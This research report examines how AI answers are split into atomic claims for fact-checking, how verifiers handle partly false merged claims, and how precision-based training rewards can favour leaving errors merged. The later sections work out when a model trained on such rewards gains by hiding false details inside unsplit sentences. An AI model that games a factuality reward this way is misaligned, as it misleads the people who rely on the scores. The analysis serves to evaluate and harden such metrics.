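*CREDENCE* provides a direct count that fits this estimate well. It counts inputs where the repair step left the extractor's output unchanged and a claim was still flagged. Across all test sets, these made up 10.3% of inputs for Gemma-3-12b, 11.3% for Phi-3-mini and 15.0% for Qwen3-8B. These are minimum figures for the extractors because they exclude flagged outputs that the repair step changed. In the affected lists, about four in ten claims were flagged on average, which is consistent with one merged claim in a list of two or three.

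The chance of a failure grows with the length of the answer. If 15% of sentences produce a flagged claim, an answer with ten such sentences has about an 80% chance of containing at least one flagged claim. At 6.4%, the chance is about 48%. Both figures are probably too high for typical answers, which also contain simple sentences with nothing to split.

Another weakness of a per-claim rate is that an extractor can lower it by adding unnecessary claims. If one claim in a list of two is merged, the rate is 50%. Adding eight repetitions of the other claim lowers the rate to 10%, though the merged claim is still there. The effect may be small in practice, but extractors do differ in how much they repeat claims. On the social-media set, Qwen3-8B returned 10.9 claims per input with FActScore's prompt (5.7% near-duplicates) and 9.9 with *CREDENCE*'s (1.9% near-duplicates).

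### An audit of veterinary answers

A careful reader can catch attached details that a grammar check misses. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite. Its extractor was Gemini 3 Flash, with a short prompt asking for single, standalone facts. The researchers examined the output for 120 randomly chosen text segments, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. Three of these, or 2.5% of all the segments, were cases of under-splitting. In five others, the extractor had slightly changed the meaning. Two had unclear references, and one had uninformative claims.

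None of the three involved two full clauses joined by "and". The problem in each was a detail that the extractor had left attached:

- One claim gave both the dose of a painkiller and how often the animals received it.
- Another described a study as prospective, randomised and double-blinded, with 16 female dogs.
- A third combined the existence of trials of an enriched diet with the finding that the diet worked.

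Kartáč and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard than *CREDENCE* and still found fewer failures. Their full dataset has about four claims per segment, so three merged claims in 120 segments would be roughly 0.6% of all claims, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Wikipedia. The newer model may be better at splitting, and veterinary answers differ from Wikipedia sentences that editors chose because they were compound. With only three cases, the true rate per segment could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 7%.

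The readers may also have missed some merged claims. Another claim in the list with the 16 dogs is that the animals received 5 mg/kg of the drug trazodone orally. This combines a dose with a route of administration, much as the painkiller claim combines a dose with a frequency, but in their comments on that list, the researchers mention only the description of the study. Even experts looking for merged claims may apply a fine standard unevenly.

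To see whether the problems mattered, Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 faulty lists by hand and reran the rest of the scoring. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to claims that could cause harm if wrong. It changed by an average of 0.07 across the corrected segments, or 0.006 across all 120. On balance, the faulty lists had scored slightly too high. Correcting them lowered the score in five segments, raised it in two and left it unchanged in four. The biggest change was from 1.000 to 0.733, in a segment that had looked fully supported.

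The average effect is small, mainly because most segments had no fault. But the simulation covers all 11 faulty segments, including the eight with other problems, so the 0.07 doesn't measure the effect of under-splitting alone.

### Prompts and methods that split less

Some extractors return merged claims because their designers wanted fewer or broader claims. Wanner and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that some extraction methods did not split conjunctions. Magomere and colleagues show how widely methods now differ. They compared extraction with FActScore's prompt, with VeriScore's prompt, and with Lu and colleagues' DyDecomp, which learns when to split a text further by using the verifier's confidence as its reward. The table shows the average number of claims per input.

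| Input | FActScore prompt | VeriScore prompt | DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from ChatGPT | 11.08 | 2.85 | 1.59 |
| Longer passages from ChatGPT | 17.55 | 5.76 | 1.64 |
| Whole answers from Microsoft Copilot | 72.56 | 28.00 | 1.72 |
| Average over six test settings | 22.92 | 8.33 | 1.66 |

Both prompts ran on Llama-3.1-8B for the sentences and passages, so the fourfold difference on single sentences comes from the instructions and worked examples. Magomere and colleagues took the two prompts' figures for Copilot from an earlier study with a similar set-up. DyDecomp differs in both method and model, as it splits claims with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

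These counts are not error rates. FActScore's prompt produces many overlapping claims, and human raters scored it near zero on avoiding repetition. VeriScore's prompt leaves out content judged impossible to check. An ideal list could therefore be much shorter than FActScore's and still contain no merged claims.

DyDecomp's numbers are harder to explain that way. If it returns at least one claim for every input, an average of 1.59 means that it returned only one claim for at least 41% of the single sentences. Lu and colleagues built those inputs by merging pairs of facts, so DyDecomp should have split many of them into two claims. The average barely rises for passages with twice as many facts, or even for whole answers from Copilot, where VeriScore's prompt yields 28 claims. An extractor that returns one or two claims for a long answer has either left most of it merged or dropped much of the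 content.

Training an extractor to suit its verifier can also make it split less. Before training, Magomere and colleagues' extractor returned an average of 2.00 claims per sentence on one test set. They then rewarded it for producing correctly formatted lists that led the verifier to the right overall verdict, with more reward when the verifier was confident, and the average fell to 1.49. On longer answers from another test set, it fell from 5.05 to 3.40. Adding worked examples from a larger model and the judge's checklist raised the averages to 2.36 and 5.22. Without these additions, rewarding the verifier's success did little to encourage splitting and apparently discouraged it.

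A prompt can also explicitly instruct the extractor to merge claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. Its extraction prompt defines an atomic fact as one distinct piece of information but also warns against splitting too finely. Where the same subject and verb apply to several objects, the prompt instructs the extractor to "list them in one fact". Under that rule, an extractor would return "The clinic treated miners and dockers" as a single claim.

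The researchers give an example from an answer about blood tests for prostate cancer. One extracted claim says that two measures, %p2PSA and the Prostate Health Index, were more accurate predictors. Another says that the Prostate Health Index did not outperform either of two further measures. Each claim makes two comparisons, and one comparison could be right while the other is wrong. *CREDENCE*'s check would probably pass both claims because each has only one clause.

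Choi and colleagues asked three annotators to review claims that GPT-5 had extracted. All three approved 98.9% of the claims for questions with a definite answer and 97.9% for open-ended questions. Because the annotators' instructions were adapted from the model's prompts, their approval shows that GPT-5 followed its instructions, which included keeping some lists together. A researcher using a finer definition of an atomic claim could reject many of the same claims while agreeing on what they mean.

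### Why the rate for false claims may differ

All these rates count true and false claims together, so they don't measure how many of the false parts end up inside merged claims. That number matters more for factual precision.

Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 claims, of which 950 are atomic and 50 are merged claims with two parts each. The under-splitting rate is 5%, but the merged claims hold 100 of the 1,050 parts, so they contain 9.5% of the false parts if errors are spread evenly. The share could be higher if a model gets the main event right and the attached date, place or qualification wrong, since those are the details that extractors seem to leave attached. Merged claims could then hold, for example, 40% of the false parts while the under-splitting rate is still 5%.

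*CREDENCE* calculates its rates without checking whether the claims are true, and the veterinary audit has too few merged claims to compare true ones with false ones. Neither can rule out that the rate among false parts is several times the overall rate.

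## How verifiers judge a claim that is partly true and partly false

A false part inside a merged claim can still lower the score, because the verifier may detect it and reject the claim. A claim that joins several assertions is true only if all of them are true, so a verifier that followed VeriScore's rule perfectly would reject every partly false claim.

In practice, verifiers label some mixed claims as supported. The share a verifier labels this way is its acceptance rate, *a*, which is 0 for a perfect verifier and 1 for one that overlooks every false part.

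### What "dominant" could mean

A verifier reads the claim and the evidence together and produces one label. Nothing forces it to reach a verdict on each part first. *CREDENCE* offers an explanation of what can go wrong: if the evidence strongly supports two assertions out of three, that support can outweigh the contradiction of the third. On this hypothesis, the label follows the dominant part of the claim. But "dominant" could mean at least three things:

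- The majority of the parts. A claim passes if most of what it asserts is true.
- The main clause. A claim passes if its central statement is true, whatever its relative clauses and asides contain.
- The part with evidence. A claim passes if the retrieved passages support the part they happen to cover.

The Brandt sentence doesn't let us tell these apart, because most of its parts are true, its main clause is true, and a search would probably return pages about the clinic. Rearranging the sentence helps. Suppose Brandt never taught in Paris, besides never training in Vienna.

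| Sentence | If the majority decides | If the main clause decides |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt, who trained in Vienna, founded the clinic in 1952 and ran it until 1970. | Accept | Accept |
| Brandt, who founded the clinic in 1952 and ran it until 1970, trained in Vienna. | Accept | Reject |
| Brandt, who trained in Vienna and taught in Paris, founded the clinic. | Reject | Accept |

If the evidence determines the verdict, the wording of the claim matters much less than which passages the verifier is given. A verifier given only a history of the clinic would accept all three sentences, and one given only an accurate account of Brandt's education would reject all three.

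Under each meaning, a verifier would be most likely to miss a different kind of error: a false part among many true ones if the verdict depends on the majority of parts, a false background clause if it depends on the main clause, and a false detail that few web pages mention if it depends on the evidence.

### Unsplit claims that passed

*CREDENCE* gives a pair of claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research papers. Both state that the gene variant APOE4, in neurons grown from stem cells, increases the production of one protein and the phosphorylation of another. One version ends with "delaying GABA neuron degeneration" and the other with "causing GABA neuron degeneration". The verifier labelled both as supported when it checked them whole. When each was split into three claims, it accepted all three parts of the "delaying" version and rejected the last part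 of the "causing" version, which matched the labels in the example.

The two versions contradict each other, so at least one of the unsplit verdicts was wrong. Splitting may not have corrected the mistake, however. The example labels the "causing" version false, but APOE4 is the best-known genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that version is the true one. If the labels are swapped, the verifier was right to accept the "causing" version whole and wrong to reject its last part after the split.

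The pair also can't show which kind of dominance applies, because the two parts that are the same in both versions outnumber the disputed part and also form the main clause. The disputed part is a participial phrase at the end.

Magomere and colleagues give the example of a biography which states that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and adds, in a relative clause, that he received three high honours there as a postgraduate. Their extractor didn't split the sentence. The evidence described Taylor as a Fellow of the college and confirmed the honours, but it didn't mention attendance. The verifier accepted the claim, although the human label was "not supported".

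Here the unsupported part is the main clause and the supported part is the relative clause, the reverse of what the main-clause reading predicts. A majority rule doesn't explain the verdict either, because one part is supported and one is not. The verdict is consistent with the idea that a claim passes when the retrieved passages cover some of it. But splitting the claim might not have helped. The researchers also attribute the error to the verifier treating a fellowship as proof of attendance, and it could have made the same mistake on a claim that mentioned only attendance. They consider the human label debatable too.

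The error analysis describes the acceptance of composite claims on partial evidence as a recurring pattern but doesn't count the cases. Two of its other examples show that a verifier can also accept false or unsupported claims for reasons other than under-splitting. In one, the verifier accepted the claim that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from the Argentina national team, even though the extractor had separated it from the true claims about his clubs. This claim is impossible because national teams don't lend players. In the other, the verifier accepted that the baseball player Eric Hacker was a free agent as of March 2023, based on evidence that he had been one in earlier periods.

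Any estimate of *a* should therefore be compared with the rate at which the same verifier accepts false atomic claims. If the two rates are equal, under-splitting doesn't explain why the verifier accepts the false parts.

### What the SciFact gain measures

*CREDENCE*, which gives the "causing" example, used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to split claims and a fine-tuned version of the same model to verify them. On SciFact, accuracy rose from 54.1% without splitting to 79.9% with it. The table gives the results on all five test sets, including a comparison with FActScore's splitting prompt.

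| Test set | Unsplit | *CREDENCE* prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The 25.8-point accuracy gain on SciFact is too large to come only from the obvious compound sentences. Of the 188 claims, 12% join two or more assertions with a coordinating conjunction such as "and". Even if splitting had corrected the verifier's judgment on all of these, accuracy would have risen by only 12 points, so at least 13.8 points must have come from other claims. Some of those may contain further assertions in participial phrases or relative clauses, but the verifier may have improved on others for reasons unrelated to mixed claims.

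One likely reason is that the test set, SciFact, has 124 false claims and only 64 true ones. A program that always answered "refute" would be right 66% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the unsplit verifier. Any change that makes a verifier reject more claims can therefore raise accuracy, even if the verifier gets no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Whether splitting makes the system reject more claims depends on how it combines the verdicts on the parts, and the paper describes two rules. In one passage, the whole claim takes the label that the majority of its parts received. In another, a single refuted part is enough to refute the whole, and the paper states that this is not a majority vote. In the "causing" example, two parts were supported and one was refuted, so a majority vote would have left the verdict at "support", as it was before the split, and only the stricter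 rule changes it.

None of the three published SciFact accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 188, so the runs may not all have covered the same claims.

The other test sets are not ideal for studying mixed claims. The researchers removed PubHealth's "mixture" examples, which are probably the most relevant, along with those labelled unproven. On LIAR-PLUS, they counted "half-true" statements as true. A strict rule should do badly on those statements, so the 15.9-point gain there is hard to attribute to better detection of false parts.

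Accuracy can rise while a verifier gets worse at ranking true claims above false ones. *CREDENCE* reports that across four datasets, FActScore-style splitting raised accuracy by an average of 13.7 points but lowered the area under the curve, which measures this ranking, on all four.

### Merging facts on purpose

A cleaner test would merge facts whose truth is known. Lu and colleagues did this with facts from FActScore's ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies. They labelled a merged claim true only if every fact in it was true.

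Their main measure was the verifier's confidence, which they define as

confidence = |P(True) − P(False)|,

the gap between the probabilities that the verifier assigns to its two possible answers. It peaked at a different claim size for each verifier.

Confidence doesn't reveal the acceptance rate, though, because a verifier can be equally confident in accepting a mixed claim and in rejecting it.

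Accuracy is also hard to interpret, because merging facts makes more claims false. If each fact is independently true with probability *p*, a claim with *n* facts is true with probability pⁿ. With *p* = 0.62, 38% of single-fact claims are false, compared with 62% of two-fact claims and 85% of four-fact claims. A verifier that called every claim false would therefore score higher accuracy as the claims got longer.

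In tests by Lu and colleagues, some verifiers seem to have rejected almost every claim. One test combined Wanner and colleagues' very fine splitting with a verifier that had no evidence. Its accuracy on the ChatGPT claims was 37.8% for claims with one fact, 61.0% for two and 83.5% for four, almost exactly what a program that always answered "false" would score. On the four-fact claims, four splitting methods all scored exactly 83.5% when the verifier had worked examples but no evidence, most likely because they all led it to reject every claim.

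Which method scores higher can also depend on the share of false claims. Lu and colleagues compared FActScore's method with DyDecomp, which leaves most claims nearly whole. FActScore's method rejected more claims and did better where more of them were false. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, most of which were false, it scored 84.4% with retrieved evidence, against 65.2% for DyDecomp. On four-fact claims from PerplexityAI, most of which were true, it scored 48.3%, against 66.4% for DyDecomp.

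### Estimating the acceptance rate

To tell whether a verifier is accurate or merely strict, we need to know how many true and false claims it passed. Magomere and colleagues ran several extractors on the same set of 115 four-fact ChatGPT claims. If always answering "false" scores 83.5% on that set, 96 of the claims are false and 19 are true.

The reported scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. Given the total numbers of true and false claims, these two scores determine how many of each the verifier accepted. A whole claim counted as supported only if the verifier accepted every claim extracted from it.

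| Extraction method | Claims per input | False inputs accepted | True inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.64 | 42 of 93 (45%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Their own prompt, untrained | 3.50 | 16 of 96 (17%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Their own prompt, trained | 4.26 | 10 of 96 (10%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| VeriScore prompt | 5.76 | 5 of 96 (5%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| FActScore prompt | 17.55 | 3 of 96 (3%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

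DyDecomp's published figures fit only if three false claims went unscored.

Most of the false inputs are probably mixed, since four facts are seldom all false together. The 45% in the first row is therefore a rough estimate of *a* for a system that splits very little. It could be too low for completely unsplit claims, because DyDecomp split some claims. It could also be too high, because a false fact that the extractor dropped would pass unchecked.

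The first row also used a different verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The other four rows share a verifier, MiniCheck, and an 8-billion-parameter extractor. Among the three untrained prompts, those that produced more claims let fewer false inputs pass, but also fewer true ones.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true atomic claims and 20% of false ones, with independent errors. An input split into four claims, one of them false, passes with probability

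0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 15%,

and an input with four true claims passes with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

With 17 claims, these become about 4% and 17%. The rates are invented, but the results are close to those in the table. Every extra claim gives the verifier another chance to reject the input, rightly or wrongly, so a low acceptance rate after splitting doesn't by itself show that the verifier found the false part.

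With the same prompt, the extractor let through fewer false inputs after training than before, and a slightly larger number of true ones. Training seems to have made it better at telling true inputs from false ones as well as stricter, although the difference on true inputs was only one claim out of 19.

The trade-off is clearer still for long answers. Magomere and colleagues also tested 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, averaging the verifier's scores over each answer's claims. With DyDecomp, which produced fewer than two claims per answer, the verifier accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but rejected only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. With their trained extractor, which produced about 31 claims per answer, it rejected 50.0% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61.1% of the supported ones.

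Magomere and colleagues attribute DyDecomp's failure partly to retrieval, since a search on a long merged claim is less likely to find evidence against one detail. This fits the idea that the part with evidence determines the verdict. But balanced accuracy was only 50.9% for DyDecomp and 55.5% for the trained extractor, and guessing gives 50%. Most of the change was a shift from accepting answers to rejecting them. When the researchers replaced the verifier MiniCheck with ClearCheck, the same extractor produced the opposite problem, with too many answers labelled unsupported.

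### Mixed claims and mixed evidence

Mixed claims are different from mixed evidence, which means that sources disagree about a claim. Even an atomic claim can have mixed evidence, as "The clinic opened in 1952" does if one archive dates the opening to 1952 and another to 1954. The Brandt sentence is a mixed claim even if every source agrees about her life.

The two problems are related because in both, a verifier sees support and contradiction but must return one label. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied language model judges that had a better option, since they could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The judges saw 150 real-world claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. They were also given all the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, so a failed search can't explain their mistakes.

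A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models, tested individually, did so more often:

| Judge | Chose a direction |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

The prompt strongly favored "conflicting" over "refutes". It listed four situations that call for "conflicting", instructed the judges not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all answered "conflicting". When Xu replaced this with a neutral description of the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

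These rates count "supports" and "refutes" together, so they don't show how often mixed claims are accepted. In an ordinary two-label system, rejecting a mixed claim is correct, and the panel's answer was "refutes" in two of the cases that the paper describes in detail, one about face masks and one about chain migration. The 150 claims may also combine both kinds of problem, since the first situation in the prompt is a claim with several parts, some supported and others refuted.

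The study does help explain how a verifier can go wrong even when it has all the relevant evidence. Xu asked the judges separately whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. Two of the four judges gave answers reliable enough to use. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. In most of these cases, the models could identify the contrary evidence when asked, but it hadn't changed their verdict. Similarly, a verifier might be able to find the false part of a mixed claim and still accept the whole claim.

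Asking the judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four, with drawbacks similar to those of splitting. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 17 fewer of the conflicting claims, but it also labelled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims as "conflicting".

Confidence was little help in finding the errors. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a direction and 0.93 when it correctly chose one. Using confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, as DyDecomp's training does, is therefore risky.

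The labels are uncertain. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims using the same written instructions, and there was no claim where both said the conflict should be preserved. Xu therefore presents the rates as disagreements with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed errors.

### When splitting brings little or no gain

Several studies have found that splitting claims before verification often doesn't improve verdicts, although it should if verifiers often overlooked false parts. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), who introduced the MiniCheck verifier, and Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, both found little or no gain. MiniCheck is trained to check each fact in a claim, so splitting the claim first may help it less.

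Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that the effect of splitting a claim depends on the verifier. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of this work, splitting helps weaker verifiers more than stronger ones because it gives them simpler claims. A strong verifier can already handle several parts at once, so it gains less from splitting, and the extractor's mistakes can still make its verdicts wrong.

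FActScore's prompt lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on FEVER, a set of mostly short and simple claims, and by 19.7 points on CovidFact. *CREDENCE* attributes this to excessive splitting and lost context. In one example, the splitting removed the figure "1,000" from a claim about a period of 1,000 years. In another, it turned a report of what people said they thought into a plain statement of what they believed. A verifier may judge the altered claims correctly and still give the wrong answer about the original.

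An average over a whole test set can also hide a real effect on mixed claims. Suppose that 10% of the claims are mixed and that splitting cuts their acceptance rate from 45% to 10%, which raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points. If splitting also causes new errors on 4% of the remaining claims, those errors lower accuracy by 3.6 points, and the experiment shows no overall gain. Both changes matter to someone choosing a system, but only the 3.5-point gain measures how well splitting exposes false parts.

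These experiments also measure something narrower than factual precision, namely whether the verdict on a whole claim is right. A strict verifier that rejects the Brandt sentence is scored as correct, and splitting can't improve that score, even though the sentence's two true parts don't count toward precision. A verifier with *a* = 0 would therefore still give too low a precision for an answer with unsplit mixed claims.

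### False details in background clauses

People seem to check some parts of a sentence less carefully than others. Baker and Wagner (1987) found that readers evaluating statements for truth were more likely to miss false information when the sentence presented it as logically subordinate to its main point. The relative clause about Vienna in the Brandt sentence is subordinate in this way, so a reader may take it as background and check the claim about the clinic more carefully.

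Language models learn from human writing, but they may not share this weakness. A verifier with a passage about Brandt's education might find the contradiction equally easily in either position. In the Taylor case, the verifier missed a problem in the main clause, which suggests the opposite pattern.

None of the verifier experiments described above moves the same false part between a main clause and a background clause while keeping the other facts and the evidence fixed, so they can't settle whether its position affects the verdict. Lu and colleagues varied the number of facts, and *CREDENCE* split the claims. In the errors that Magomere and colleagues describe, wording and evidence vary together.

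A direct test would use pairs like the first two sentences in the table about Brandt. Both sentences in a pair would have the same true and false parts, but the false part would be in a relative clause in the first and in the main clause in the second. The verifier would see the same passages for both, so retrieval couldn't affect the result. A higher acceptance rate for the first sentence would show that the verdict depends on which part is in the main clause. Adding more true parts would measure the effect of a true majority, and removing the passage that contradicts the false part would measure the effect of missing evidence. The test would also need fully true versions, to show whether a verifier that rejects more mixed claims is finding the errors or just rejecting more claims of every kind.

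## What an unsplit claim does to the score and the reward

An unsplit claim can raise or lower a score, depending on how often the verifier accepts mixed claims. The calculation below is original to this report. It starts from the definition of factual precision and assumes the verifier is always right about atomic claims, so any distortion comes from the unsplit claim alone.

### The threshold for precision

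Suppose an answer yields T claims that are all true, plus one sentence with t true parts and f false parts. If the extractor splits the sentence, each part gets its own verdict:

precision when split = (T + t) / (T + t + f).

If the extractor leaves the sentence whole, it adds just one claim, which the verifier accepts with probability *a*. On average,

precision when merged = (T + a) / (T + 1).

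Merging "pays" if the second number is larger than the first. Solving for *a* gives the acceptance rate above which that happens:

a* = (t + T(1 − f)) / (T + t + f).

With one false part, the term containing (1 − f) disappears and the threshold is simply

a* = t / (T + t + 1).

The Brandt sentence has two true parts and one false one. Put it in an answer with nine other claims, all true, and there are three possible results:

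| What happens to the sentence | Supported claims | All claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three claims | 11 | 12 | 0.917 |
| Left whole and accepted | 10 | 10 | 1.000 |
| Left whole and rejected | 9 | 10 | 0.900 |

Compared with splitting, leaving the sentence whole gains 0.083 if the verifier accepts it and loses 0.017 if the verifier rejects it. Leaving it whole therefore produces a net gain on average when *a* exceeds one sixth. The rough estimate of 45% for a system that splits very little is well above that threshold.

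When a merged claim is rejected, the writer loses credit for its two true parts, but this barely changes the ratio because the answer has plenty of other true claims. The threshold falls to one sixteenth with 29 other true claims instead of nine, and rises to two thirds if the Brandt sentence is the whole answer.

Adding true parts to the sentence raises the threshold because more credit is at stake. With five true parts, one false part and nine other claims, the threshold is one third. But if verifiers tend to judge a sentence by the majority of its parts, the extra true parts would also raise *a*, and the formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

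The assumption that everything else in the answer is true also matters a great deal. If only S of the T other claims are true, the threshold for a sentence with one false part becomes

a* = t(T − S + 1) / (T + t + 1).

If six of the nine other claims are true, merging the Brandt sentence raises the score only when its acceptance rate is above two thirds, instead of one sixth. Two extra supported claims raise a poor answer's score a lot, so losing them outweighs the benefit of hiding one error. The incentive to merge therefore grows as the model becomes more accurate.

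### Two errors in one sentence

Now suppose that Brandt did found the clinic, but trained somewhere other than Vienna and left in 1965, not 1970. The sentence then contains one true claim and two false ones. If it is split, the answer has 10 supported claims out of 12, for a precision of 0.833. If it is left whole and rejected, the answer has 9 supported claims out of 10, for a precision of 0.9.

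So merging raises the score here even if the verifier correctly rejects every mixed claim. Counting the two errors as one raises the score more than losing the true part lowers it. In the formula, the threshold is negative (−2/3). When all the other claims are true, merging has this effect for any sentence with two false parts, provided the answer has more other claims than the sentence has true parts.

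Neither a better verifier nor partial credit can solve this problem. Suppose the verifier gave the merged claim a score of one third, the share of its parts that are true. The answer would then score (9 + 1/3)/10, or 0.933, which is even further above the correct 0.833. The claim's score is fair, but it counts once in the average instead of three times. Weighting each claim by its number of parts would fix the average, but a system that could count the parts reliably could probably split them too.

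### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Precision is only one way to score a list of verdicts. The table gives the acceptance rate above which merging raises the expected score under several scoring rules, again with nine other true claims. F1 is the VeriScore formula, which sets a target of K supported claims.

| Rule | Two true parts, one false | One true part, two false |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Above 0.17 | Always pays |
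| All or nothing | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Supported minus unsupported claims | Never pays | Above 0 |
| F1 with K = 12 | Never pays | Above 0.17 |
| F1 with K = 9 | Above 0.17 | Always pays |

An all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if the verifier supports every extracted claim and 0 otherwise. If the sentence is split, its false part guarantees a 0. If it is left whole, the verifier accepts it with probability *a* and the reward is 1, so merging raises the expected reward whenever *a* is above zero. This rule is the one most exposed to a verifier that sometimes overlooks an error, even though it looks strict.

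Scoring by the number of supported claims minus the number of unsupported ones works better for the original Brandt sentence. Splitting the sentence gives the answer a score of 11 − 1 = 10. Leaving it whole gives 10 if the verifier accepts it and 8 if not, so merging can at best tie. This is because the sentence has two true parts, each worth a full point when split. In general, merging raises the expected score under this rule when *a* exceeds (t − f + 1)/2, however long the rest of the answer is. With one true part and two false ones, the threshold is zero, so merging helps whenever the verifier might accept the sentence.

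The effect of merging on F1 depends on how many supported claims the answer has relative to its target, K. At K = 12, the split answer has 11 supported claims and scores 0.917. Merging leaves at most 10, for a score of 0.909, so it can't raise the score. At K = 9, the answer has more supported claims than it needs. It scores 0.957 when split, 1.0 when merged and accepted, and 0.947 when merged and rejected, so merging raises the expected score if the probability of acceptance is above about 0.17. That threshold rises sharply to 0.57 at K = 10, and at K = 11 merging never raises the score.

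Real targets are often well above what a model achieves. Amatya and colleagues used K = 20 for biographies, and their untrained model averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6. The Brandt sentence should always be split when it is added to an answer like that. Even the version with two errors would need an acceptance rate of about 0.49 as a single claim to score as well as it does when split.

But K also depends on the extractor, because it is the median number of claims across a pool of answers. An extractor that merges claims throughout the pool produces shorter lists and a lower K, which makes the target easier to reach and weakens the protection. The choice of models in the pool matters too. Amatya and colleagues found that changing them could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

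### The VeriScore-based reward

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the 2025 method that trains a model on VeriScore's counts, combines three terms. For an answer with S supported claims out of N extracted, Chen and colleagues define it as

reward = S/(N + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when the extractor finds no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, which switched off the detail term.

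The added 1 also helps here. It acts as one more unsupported claim in every answer, which makes true claims more valuable. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at the same precision, the first term rises with the number of claims. For the Brandt sentence with nine other true claims, that term is 0.846 when the sentence is split, 0.909 when it is merged and accepted, and 0.818 when it is merged and rejected. The threshold rises from one sixth to 4/13, or about 0.31. Luo and colleagues leave out the 1 when they describe this reward as a baseline, which would return the threshold to one sixth.

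If the logarithm is natural, turning on the detail term raises the threshold only slightly, to 0.32 at λ = 0.01 and 0.46 at λ = 0.1. Ruling out merging in this example would require λ above about 0.72. A value that high would probably do more harm than good, since at λ = 0.1 the trained model's answers already won only 45.7% of comparisons with the original model's, down from 54.4% with the detail term off.

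An answer with nine other claims, all of them true, is a convenient example but an atypical one. Across six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report an average of 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer before training, and 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported afterwards. The next table gives the thresholds under the first term of the reward when one more sentence is added to answers with those averages.

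| Added sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two true parts, one false | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| One true part, one false | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One true part, two false | 0.01 | Always pays |

Before training, leaving a sentence with one error and two true parts unsplit raises the expected reward only if the verifier accepts nearly all such claims. After training, the acceptance rate only has to exceed 0.58, which is still above the rough estimate of 0.45. For a sentence with one error and one true part, the threshold is 0.30. Leaving a sentence with two errors unsplit raises the expected reward at almost any acceptance rate. If a policy does respond to these incentives, the pressure to under-split should be stronger late in training than at the start, and strongest for sentences with several errors.

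However, getting the Brandt sentence accepted whole adds only about 0.01 to the reward in the average answer after training. The judge's preference is worth 0.1, so a merged sentence clumsy enough to lose the comparison would lower the reward by about ten times what it added. But the judge compares whole answers, and one awkward sentence will seldom decide the result. The judge term does little else to discourage merging, because W doesn't depend on how many claims the extractor returns.

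### Other rewards that average over claims

Several other training methods average over claims in some form, and the same arithmetic applies to that part of their rewards. Amatya and colleagues describe two from 2024. FLAME ranks a model's answers to factual questions by plain precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. FactAlign labels an answer desirable if its F1, computed with a target of 100 supported claims, exceeds the model's own average. Few answers reach that target, so FactAlign gives the model much less reason to merge claims.

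*FARCA* applies its factual reward to the model's reasoning, not to the final answer. It takes a reliability-weighted average of the scores of all the facts in the reasoning, then adds or subtracts 1 for the format and 1 for the correctness of the answer. Because each fact's score runs from −1 to 1, a verifier could give a mixed claim a cautious score near 0. If the Brandt sentence appeared beside nine true claims, the average, ignoring reliability weights, would then be 0.9 with the sentence left whole and 0.833 with it split. Leaving it whole gives the higher average whenever the verifier scores it above −2/3.

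*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds a safeguard, although its designers meant it to encourage fuller answers. Before training starts, they sample the original model's answers to each question, verify the claims and keep the most important supported ones as a checklist, about ten or eleven items per question. During training, a verifier labels each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two parts of the reward come from these labels:

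recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted).

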